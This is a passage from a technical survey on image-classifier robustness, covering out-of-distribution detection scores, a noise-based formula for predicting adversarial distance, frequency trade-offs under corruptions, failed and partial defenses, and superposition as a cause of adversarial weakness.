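| Energy score alone | 90.0% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 76.8% | 59.4% |
| ReAct | 89.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
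| ASH-S | 82.9% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| SCALE | 85.2% | 81.3% | 90.4% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| RAS | 90.2% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 83.8% | 84.9% |

SCALE is the best method for the ImageNet ResNet-50 but does worse than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10. Guglielmo and Masana attribute this to a condition in SCALE's theory, which requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation to be higher for activations from familiar images than for those from OOD images. The condition failed in three of the four standard OpenOOD setups. A tester can check whether it holds before choosing a method, using the statistics from the second step of the procedure.

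The failures on EfficientNet and ConvNeXt have another cause. These networks do not end with a ReLU, so their penultimate activations can be negative, and positive and negative values cancel in $r$. For example, activations of 3, 1, −2 and −1.9 add up to 0.1, so if only the highest unit counts in the denominator, $r$ is 0.03, although the layer is strongly active. Kim and colleagues use absolute values, which gives $7.9/3\approx2.6$. In their tests, this change alone raised SCALE's AUROC on ConvNeXt-B from 64.3 to 81.5 percent. Transformers have the same problem, and *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls to nearly chance level on a transformer trained on ImageNet.

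Kim and colleagues also check how well an image's activations agree about the predicted class. They add up the contributions that raise the largest logit, $C_p$, and the sizes of those that lower it, $C_n$, and calculate

$$A=\frac{C_n}{C_p+C_n}.$$

A logit of 4 could come from $5-1$, with $A=0.17$, or from $10-6$, with $A=0.38$. OOD images tended to have higher values of $A$ in all the networks plotted, so the method reduces $r$ in proportion to $A$. For ConvNeXt-B, the AUROC reached 86.3 percent. For ResNet-50, it rose only from SCALE's 90.2 percent to 90.7 percent, so recent progress has been much greater on networks with negative activations than on ordinary ReLU networks. On CIFAR-100, the method did worse than several older ones.

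*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that changing activations works less well on textures, as Sun and colleagues had found for the ResNet-50. Combining this method with a score based on distance to familiar images made up for the weakness and lowered the FPR95 by 4.9 points compared with SCALE.

Published FPR95 values may not be comparable between papers. For the energy score, with the ImageNet ResNet-50 and the same five OOD sets, Guglielmo and Masana report 50.5 percent and Kim and colleagues 64.9 percent, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.3 points. A possible reason is that some programs treat OOD images as the positive class, so they set the threshold to catch 95 percent of OOD images and report the share of familiar images rejected. This would give a lower FPR95 here because familiar scores are more spread out than OOD scores. AUROC does not depend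 on which class is positive, so it is safer for comparing papers.

### Images close to the trained classes

OpenOOD distinguishes far-OOD images, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, from near-OOD images, which are closer to the trained classes. Kim and colleagues report these AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | Textures (far) | MNIST digits (far) |
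|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Energy score alone | 85.0% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| ReAct | 84.9% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 99.3% |
| ASH-S | 79.3% | 81.5% | 81.9% | 98.5% |
| SCALE | 80.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 98.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 88.2% | 89.0% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

On both near-OOD sets, ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE do worse than softmax confidence, the simplest score in the table. Kim and colleagues' method does about 2 points better than softmax confidence, but its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is still 52.7 percent, so it classifies more than half of those images as familiar.

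ImageNet has a similar problem. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests of the ResNet-50, the average energy score was 17.2 for familiar images, 11.4 for iNaturalist and 14.0 for SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set. If the scores were normally distributed, their means and standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 89 percent for iNaturalist but only 72 percent for SSB-Hard. RAS raised the AUROC by 4.8 points on iNaturalist and by 3.5 points on NINCO, the other near-OOD set, but lowered it by 0.8 points on SSB-Hard.

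Near-OOD images can be hard to detect because they also resemble familiar images in the penultimate layer. A wolf may activate the units for fur, ears and muzzle at the same levels as a dog, so the network may classify it as a dog with high confidence even though there is no extreme activation to cap. Abbasi and Gagné plotted the features of the last convolutional layer and found OOD images very close to familiar ones, but they reduced the features to three dimensions, which can hide differences in the other dimensions.

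Adding an extra class for unfamiliar images, and training the network on examples of them, separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. The VGG-16 then put 95.4 percent of the held-out CIFAR-100 images into that class. Those images came from the same source as the extra training examples, so the result does not show how well the network would reject other kinds of unfamiliar images.

A tester can estimate how much of a network's false confidence comes from extreme activations by taking the OOD images it classifies with, say, over 90 percent confidence and sorting them by how much activation the cap removes. If most of them lose a lot of activation and the network's confidence drops, extreme activations are a plausible cause. If an image loses almost no activation and the confidence stays high, there must be another explanation, such as features the unfamiliar object shares with a trained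 class.

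## Predicting adversarial weakness from errors under random noise

A search such as PGD can miss the nearest adversarial example, so it is useful to estimate the distance to that example from the error rate under random noise, which is easier to measure. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier and close for many convolutional networks.

### The distance formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. Take a correctly classified image $x$ at L2 distance $D$ from the boundary, and let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from the image straight toward it. If we add Gaussian noise $n$, only the component $\langle u,n\rangle$ moves the image toward the boundary. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when the component exceeds $D$, so the error rate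 $p$ satisfies

$$p=\Pr\big[\langle u,n\rangle>D\big]=\Phi(-D/\sigma),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and is negative for error rates below one half. At an error rate of 1 percent it equals −2.33, so the nearest error lies at 2.33 times the noise level $\sigma_{1\%}$. The errors fill the whole region beyond the boundary, called a half-space.

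The length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\sigma=0.1$ a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original image. If a linear classifier errs on 1 percent of these copies, its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. With only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The table shows other error rates at the same noise level for CIFAR-10.

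| Error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ | Distance to nearest error | Length of typical noise, relative to that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 times |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 times |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 times |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 times |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1 percent to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise of $\sigma=0.6$, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A change of size 0.23 is also hard to see. If all the classifier's weights have the same size, an attacker can make it by changing each value by 0.004, or about one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

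### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The errors of a convolutional network need not fill a half-space. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still gives a limit for an error set $E$ of any shape. If noisy copies of an image fall in $E$ with probability $p<1/2$, then for any distance $\varepsilon$

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{dist}(x+n,E)\le\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

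Setting $\varepsilon=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ makes the right side equal to $\Phi(0)=1/2$, so at least half of the noisy copies have an error within that distance. This distance is the same expression as in the linear formula. A half-space reaches the limit exactly, so among all error sets with the same error rate, it keeps the typical noisy copy as far from an error as possible.

The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. Suppose a network were right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma=0.1$, the noisy copies' distance from the image averages 5.54, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1 percent of them are errors. A typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Conversely, a thin spike of errors may reach almost to the clean image and still have so little volume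 that random noise almost never hits it. For clean images and a nonlinear network, the half-space formula is therefore a prediction that has to be tested.

### Why damping random noise does not stop an attack

A layer with a low stable rank can shrink random noise strongly because it stretches only a few directions. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into one of them. Let $M$ be a linear map with $d$ inputs, and let every perturbation have length $\rho$. The largest possible change in the output is $\rho\|M\|_2$. For a random direction, the root-mean-square change is $\rho\|M\|_F/\sqrt d$. The ratio of the two is

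$$\frac{\rho\,\|M\|_2}{\rho\,\|M\|_F/\sqrt d}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{\|M\|_F^2/\|M\|_2^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{\text{stable rank}}}.$$

For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528. If the stable rank were 10, for example, the worst perturbation would have about 123 times the effect of a random one of equal length. The same formula holds for a whole network under very small perturbations if $M$ is the network's Jacobian.

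Suppose the image lies along the map's strongest direction, and the perturbation has 10 percent of the image's length. The relative error after the map is then 0.08 percent for random noise and 10 percent for the worst perturbation. If the map stretches the image only a tenth as much as it could, these errors rise to 0.8 percent and 100 percent. Random noise still shrinks more than tenfold relative to the signal, but the worst perturbation now causes a change as large as the signal. A falling relative error for random noise is therefore consistent with both cases.

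The difference between two logits is a single number, so a linear map that produces it has one row and a stable rank of 1. The ratio is then $\sqrt d$, or 388 for the same image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to curved boundaries. They compared how far an image must move in a random direction before its class changes with the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary between each pair of classes is flat enough, the first distance is greater by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for other shapes of noise when a linear classifier's weights are random.

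Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The shortest perturbation that works is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the nearest error, so an attacker limited to 1 percent of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. They checked this on 1,000 images for each of four pairings of network and dataset, including VGG-19 on ImageNet. With $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$, the average length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An invisible perturbation they built from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed a network's answer to "pineapple".

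These results support the theory more strongly for partly random perturbations than for fully random ones, because the flatness condition becomes stricter as $m$ shrinks and a noise test corresponds to $m=1$, far below the values in the main experiment. Fawzi and colleagues judged the curvature from two-dimensional slices through the input space because it is hard to estimate in all dimensions.

### Tests of the formula on trained networks

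Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula with Gaussian noise. For each test image, they measured $\sigma_{1\%}$ and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with noise training, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. Most results lay close to the line $D=2.33\,\sigma_{1\%}$. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

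The agreement is good evidence that the nearby errors are not surprising given how often the networks fail under noise. It is weaker evidence about any one image, because each point is the median of 50 images. The PGD search also stopped at a distance of 1, so the comparison does not cover errors farther away.

The prediction can fail because the error rate for one wrong class doesn't measure how close the errors in other classes are. In one example, the ImageNet network classified 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, with noise of $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found a much closer error, at 0.024, in the class "indri" (a kind of lemur). A half-space at that distance would contain 38 percent of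 the noisy copies, so the indri region must be narrower than a half-space unless the network classifies about that many as indris.

At $\sigma=0.05$, about 1.7 percent of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image were errors, so the formula predicts a nearest error at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also found an error at 0.33 without using gradients, by averaging a large number of the misclassified copies. Averaging works because these copies have all moved toward the boundary, while the rest of their noise is random and cancels. A half-space is also convex, so the average of errors within it is also an error.

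The second test compared the distance between noisy images and errors with the isoperimetric limit. For each image, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each, and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks tested, these distances were close to the limit. The errors are therefore about as far from noisy images as the error rate allows, and they can move much farther only if the network makes fewer errors under noise. Most of the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from this reduction in errors.

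A tester can use the formula to check an attack:

1. Measure $\sigma_{1\%}$ for each image and multiply it by 2.33.
2. Search for the nearest error with an L2 attack that may choose any wrong class, using several random starts.
3. Divide the distance found by the distance predicted, and report the median and quartiles of this ratio.
4. Where the ratio is far above 1, average many misclassified noisy copies and check whether the result is a closer error.

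A ratio far below 1 indicates narrow or curved error regions that random noise rarely hits. A ratio far above 1 may mean that the boundary bends away from the image or that the attack has failed. The fourth step helps distinguish these two cases because it does not depend on gradients.

The formula links two kinds of error without explaining why the network makes either. One proposed cause is the overlap between features in superposition.

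### Gains on noise and losses on fog

If the two kinds of robustness are linked, training that improves one should improve the other. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training and noise training each raised both $\sigma_{1\%}$ and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training raised $\sigma_{1\%}$ more, and adversarial training raised the distance more.

Adversarial training and noise training both reduced accuracy on some corruptions. On the most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, which makes images look washed out, accuracy was 85.7 percent with ordinary training, 55.3 percent with adversarial training and 19.4 percent with noise training up to $\sigma=0.1$. On the most severe fog, the figures were 76.6, 44.2 and 38.0 percent. The average over nearly all corruptions still rose, from 76.3 percent with ordinary training to 80.9 percent with adversarial training and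 81.2 percent with noise training. Training with stronger noise, up to $\sigma=0.4$, lowered the average to 74.7 percent.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) attributes the losses to the frequencies each corruption affects. Photographs are weakest at high frequencies, so Gaussian noise hides those first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to depend on low frequencies. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies, so they disturb the part of the image this network uses most.

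To test this, they added one wave at a time, with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images and measured the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both special forms of training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added noise that contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two.

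A more direct test is to remove the high frequencies and see whether the same pattern appears. Yin and colleagues trained a network whose input first passes through a filter that blocks them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
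| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| None (clean images) | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 87.3% |

The filter alone improved performance on noise and blur and worsened it on fog and contrast, although the network had not trained on noise. This is good evidence that dependence on low frequencies contributes to the trade-off. But the filter gained only 7 points on shot noise, compared with 25 for noise training, so noise training must do more than make the network ignore high frequencies.

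The frequency explanation also fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent on the most severe fog and from 96.1 to 90.9 percent on the mildest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry more of their information at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast changes as the harder kind to achieve.

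Whether adversarial training appears to improve robustness can depend on the summary metric. In these tests, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77 to 81 percent but worsened mean corruption error from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error is measured relative to the ordinary network, so added errors count for more on corruptions that network handles well, such as fog. Adversarial training raised the error rate on fog from 10.0 to 27.4 percent, a ratio of 2.7.

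The trade-off can be avoided. A network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, reached an average accuracy of 86 percent and a mean corruption error of 64. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes before training, because the benchmark includes them. The network was more accurate than the ordinary one on every corruption except pixelation.

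### Defenses that fail against both attacks and noise

Adversarial perturbations against an ordinary network contain more high-frequency change than photographs do, so people have proposed JPEG compression and other filters as defenses. Yin and colleagues show that such filters are not enough. Their ordinary network also makes errors when only fairly low frequencies change, so an attacker can look for perturbations at those frequencies instead. After adversarial training, the perturbations that PGD finds are concentrated at low frequencies.

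An attacker may not need a long search. Adding a single wave with an L2 norm of 24 lowered ImageNet accuracy to less than 10 percent at certain frequencies, although people could still recognize the images. Such a wave is much simpler than an adversarial perturbation, but it lies entirely along one direction. Gaussian noise of the same norm is spread over all 150,528 input dimensions, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 in each.

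Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses for ImageNet networks on images with Gaussian noise. The defenses included reducing the number of gray levels, JPEG compression, replacing random pixels, smoothing the image, removing noise with a trained network, and resizing and padding the image at random. Earlier work had shown that these defenses only make the gradients useless, so standard attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. None of the defenses improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas noise training clearly did.

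Testers can use this to detect a false claim of robustness with little compute. If a defense moved the nearest error from 0.2 to 1.0 and the boundary stayed roughly flat, $\sigma_{1\%}$ would rise fivefold. If it does not rise at all, there is reason to suspect that the attack missed closer errors. A rise does not prove the defense works, because a network can make fewer errors under noise and still have close errors in narrow regions.

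### An exception on handwritten digits

An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits breaks the link between the two kinds of robustness. Mądry and colleagues had trained it to resist small L-infinity perturbations, and it does. Ford and colleagues found that it nevertheless does worse than an ordinary network on most kinds of noise:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
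|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Random pixels set to black, 20 percent | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to 100 main directions of the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to apply a threshold to the pixels. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a threshold at 0.5 removes any change smaller than about 0.5, even if an attacker changes every pixel. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ pushes about 5 percent of the pixels across this threshold, or about 37 of the 784 in each image. The threshold then flips each of these pixels from black to white or the reverse, much as impulse noise would.

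A threshold is far from linear, so the half-space formula does not apply. The formula also concerns L2 distance, while the robustness here is to L-infinity changes. Poor results under random noise therefore do not prove that a defense has failed. But the threshold depends on nearly black and white images and would not work on photographs, so this exception is probably less relevant to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

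### Errors away from the training data

A different explanation is that adversarial examples lie outside the range of images the network was trained on. The set of images a source can produce is called the data manifold, and nobody knows exactly where it ends for photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore created an artificial task. A program draws a curve from a list of random numbers, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program can compute the correct answer for every image. An attacker who changes the random numbers stays on the manifold, while one who changes pixels usually leaves it.

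They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels and compared three attacks:

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | On the manifold, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Noise, $\sigma=0.08$ | Pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 92.84% |

The accuracy of nearly 99 percent on clean images therefore did not reveal the errors just outside the manifold. Noise training removed more than 90 percent of the successful pixel attacks. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, so a perturbation of 0.15 falls well inside the region the noise covers. Most of the remaining errors involved curves that nearly or barely crossed themselves, which people also find hard to judge.

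These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, because Gaussian noise also moves an image off the manifold. They add another reason why errors under noise predict adversarial weakness better than clean accuracy does: errors under noise and adversarial weakness both depend on regions that ordinary training images do not cover. Even after noise training, PGD caused many more errors than Gaussian noise of the same L2 size, so the added coverage did not close the gap between the average and the worst case.

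Noise training is much less effective for photographs. Kindermans and Staats suggest this may be because ImageNet has less data, ambiguous labels and higher resolution. When they doubled the side of their own images to 120 pixels, accuracy after noise training was 96.5 percent under a pixel attack of size 0.15. At this resolution, an attack needs a size of 0.30 to make the same change per pixel. Accuracy under that attack was 88.5 percent, lower than at the smaller resolution.

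### Adversarial perturbations from layer to layer

In the VGG-19 of Arora and colleagues, the relative error from random noise fell rapidly with depth, but the error from an adversarial perturbation can grow. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes how a network progressively amplifies a perturbation that is almost invisible in the image. A filter that removes most of the perturbation from the pixels may therefore leave enough to distort the later layers. The proposed remedy is to train the filter by comparing the features of clean and filtered images instead of their pixels. In later tests with five strong attacks, however, the defense classified only 0.04 percent of the images correctly under all five.

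Those tests come from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which also shows how the amplified perturbation appears in feature maps. In the middle layers of a ResNet-50, the maps for clean photographs were active mainly on the object. The maps for adversarial versions of the same photographs were also active across irrelevant parts of the background. No pixel in the adversarial versions had changed by more than 16 on a scale of 256.

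Xie and colleagues show examples of feature maps and not a curve of error against depth, because they found the noise hard to compare between networks whose activations differ in size. They also do not show the same maps under random noise of equal size, so the pictures alone cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of its length. A tester can make this comparison within one network:

1. Find an adversarial perturbation and record its L2 size.
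2. Shuffle its values at random among the pixels. The shuffled version has the same L2 and L-infinity size.
3. Make a second control by giving each frequency in the perturbation a random phase, which moves the waves but keeps their strength. This preserves the L2 size and the frequency content, though not the L-infinity size.
4. Plot the relative error at each layer for all three, averaged over many images and several versions of each control.

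If the shuffled perturbation shrinks with depth while the adversarial one grows, the growth is due to the adversarial perturbation's direction, not its length. If the second control grows almost as much as the attack, frequency content accounts for most of the growth. The sizes should be measured after clipping. The adversarial curve will usually stay below the theoretical maximum at intermediate layers because PGD maximizes the final loss, not the change in those layers.

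To remove the unwanted activations, Xie and colleagues added denoising blocks to a ResNet-152. The best version replaces the features $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions $j$,

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j,$$

where the weight $w$ is larger for positions with similar features and $C(x)$ makes the weights sum to 1. A small convolution then processes the result, and the block adds it to the original features. The network had four such blocks and learned them through adversarial training.

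The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5 to 55.7 percent under a 10-step PGD attack, and from 39.2 to 42.6 percent under a 2,000-step attack. The attacker could compute gradients through the blocks, so hidden gradients are a less likely explanation here than for the failed defenses. Each attack aimed at one randomly chosen class, and such attacks are easier to resist than those that can choose any wrong class.

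Xie and colleagues also tested blocks without the averaging step. These had as many parameters as the simpler denoising blocks but helped less, so the gain does not come only from a larger network. Removing the small convolution while keeping the averaging lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5 to 36.8 percent. With ordinary training, the denoising blocks did not clearly change accuracy on clean images.

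The gain of about 3 points is small compared with the effect of adversarial training, and it depends on the kind of filter. Against the five strong attacks, which did not have access to the network, simple local filters and blocks with no filter both scored around 44 percent, while averaging over all positions scored 46.4 percent. Removing noise from the features can therefore help against an attack, but a filter that works on random noise is not necessarily a good defense.

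A more recent experiment compares the directions in which random noise and attacks change the features. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They recorded how modifying the images changed the activations of the second convolutional layer, and calculated the covariance of these changes. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

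The covariance from images with Gaussian noise protected the network about as well as the covariance from adversarial images. Against AutoPGD, an automated version of PGD, accuracy was 69 percent with the Gaussian covariance and 72 percent with the adversarial one when no pixel changed by more than 0.04. At a limit of 0.18, the Gaussian covariance did better, with 33 percent accuracy compared with 25 percent. Covariances from most other corruptions gave little or no protection. This suggests that attacks and Gaussian noise change the features in similar directions, at least in this layer, although attacks change them much more efficiently.

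The experiment does not test the distance formula, and its network is far smaller than those of Ford and colleagues. Noise inside a network can also disturb the gradients that an attack uses, so a stronger test would average each gradient over many noise draws. Adversarial training still protected the network better than the added noise did. Against PGD with a limit of 0.1, Preble and colleagues report 74 percent accuracy with adversarial training and 57 percent with the noise.

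## Testing whether interference between features explains adversarial weakness

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. When one feature becomes active, features that overlap with it appear slightly active too, which is called interference. The interference from random noise mostly cancels out, but an attacker can choose a perturbation whose interference adds up. This might explain why a network can suppress noise and still fail under attack.

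### The readout of one feature

Suppose a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ has length 1 and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The next layer can read feature $j$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation and the sum is the interference, which is zero if all the directions are at right angles. On ordinary images most features are absent, so few terms contribute to the sum. A negative bias before a ReLU can remove the little interference that remains, just as it removes noise from a silent unit.

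In one example, a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. The target is absent, and the unit that reads it has a bias of −0.2. A perturbation changes each of the 100 features by 0.05, so each raises or lowers the unit's input by $0.05\times0.1=0.005$.

| Signs of the 100 changes | Interference | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random | typically 0.05 | 0 |
| All aligned | 0.5 | 0.3 |

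With random signs, the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{100}\times0.005=0.05$. The sum must reach four standard deviations to exceed the bias, which happens less than once in 20,000 draws. If the signs align, the terms add up without cancelling, and the unit activates even though its feature is absent.

This can happen when a layer has just one more feature than it has units. Suppose the 100 features lie at right angles in a layer of 100 units, and the target's direction is their sum divided by 10. That direction has length 1 and overlaps by 0.1 with each of the others. Raising all 100 features by 0.05 changes the layer's activations by 0.5 times the target's direction, so the next layer receives the same change as if the target had appeared at strength 0.5.

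The benefit to an attacker depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, the target's readout can change by 0.55 with the overlaps and by 0.05 without them. If the limit is on the L2 size, the overlaps multiply the largest possible change by

$$\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\ne j}(v_j^{\top}v_i)^2},$$

which is only 1.4 in this example. For $k$ directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{k/m}$. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 class directions in a penultimate layer of 512 units, so their overlap would also contribute a factor of about 1.4. For superposition to have a large effect under an L2 limit, hidden features must far outnumber the dimensions, or the effect must build up over several layers.

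The example also lets the attacker set each feature separately. A real attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of features a small change in the pixels can produce.

### Toy models with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks whose features they knew in advance. Each input number is one feature, which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses $n$ features into $m$ hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

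$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

The overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$. When most features were active, the network represented only as many features as it had hidden units. It represented more when features were sparse, because overlapping features were rarely active together, so their interference added less error than leaving a feature out.

Elhage and colleagues then attacked the networks with perturbations whose L2 norm was 10 percent of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

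Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work to 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which the chance that a feature was active ranged from 100 down to 10 percent. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. This works because a represented feature has a direction of length close to 1. (The printed formula divides by $n$, the number of features, which does not give features per dimension.) The measure does not carry over to ordinary ReLU networks, because doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the measure but not the output.

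Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed antipodal pairs, in which the two features point in exactly opposite directions. A likely reason is that raising one feature of such a pair lowers the readout of the other. If the other feature is absent, its readout falls below zero and the ReLU removes the change. An attacker can weaken an active feature this way but cannot make an absent one appear active.

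Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the 30 networks received different inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, but they found the opposite. Their reverse experiment avoids the problem by holding sparsity fixed and adding adversarial training, with half the loss on clean inputs and half on attacked ones. The number of features per dimension fell with adversarial training, and in the pair of networks they examined most closely, the average overlap was about half as high with it.

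The amount of superposition did not fully determine robustness. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than others with the same number of features per dimension, so how the features overlap seems to matter too. The task also differs from classification. A network that must reconstruct every feature makes an error whenever interference changes any of them, whereas a classifier makes an error only if another class scores higher than the correct one.

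### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNet-18s

Nobody knows the full list of features in a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for superposition in ResNet-18s. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations $h$ with a few directions from a long list:

$$s=\mathrm{TopK}\big(E(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=Ds+b.$$

The encoder $E$ assigns a strength to every candidate feature, TopK sets all but the $k$ largest strengths to zero, and the decoder $D$ adds up the directions of the remaining features. Training minimizes the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. There were eight times as many candidate features as dimensions in the layer, and $k$ was 8, 16 or 32.

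Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 with three that were adversarially trained against L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 and 5. At the same $k$, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because many overlapping features are hard to describe with only $k$ directions.

This experiment varied robustness and measured a stand-in for superposition, so it cannot show that superposition makes a ResNet-18 vulnerable, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge. They also write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but it could fall because each image activates fewer features. For example, two layers could each have 512 features at right angles, and so no superposition. An autoencoder with $k=8$ could perfectly reconstruct the first layer if every image activated 8 features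 there, but would lose three quarters of the squared activation in the second if every image activated 32 equally strong features. Adversarial training may reduce the number of active features, for example by making the network less responsive to fine texture and noise.

Principal component analysis would be a useful control because its directions are always at right angles, so it cannot benefit from separating overlapping features. If a fixed number of components also captures more of a robust network's activations, a simpler structure may explain much of the lower error.

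The description of the networks appears to contain a mistake. Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. With eight candidates per dimension, the last autoencoder would have 4,096 candidate features for a ResNet-18 and 16,384 for a ResNet-50. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which network the autoencoders were trained on.

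They also used their autoencoders to count the active features in clean and attacked images. The table gives averages over 100,000 images for a one-step gradient attack and for PGD.

| Layer | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
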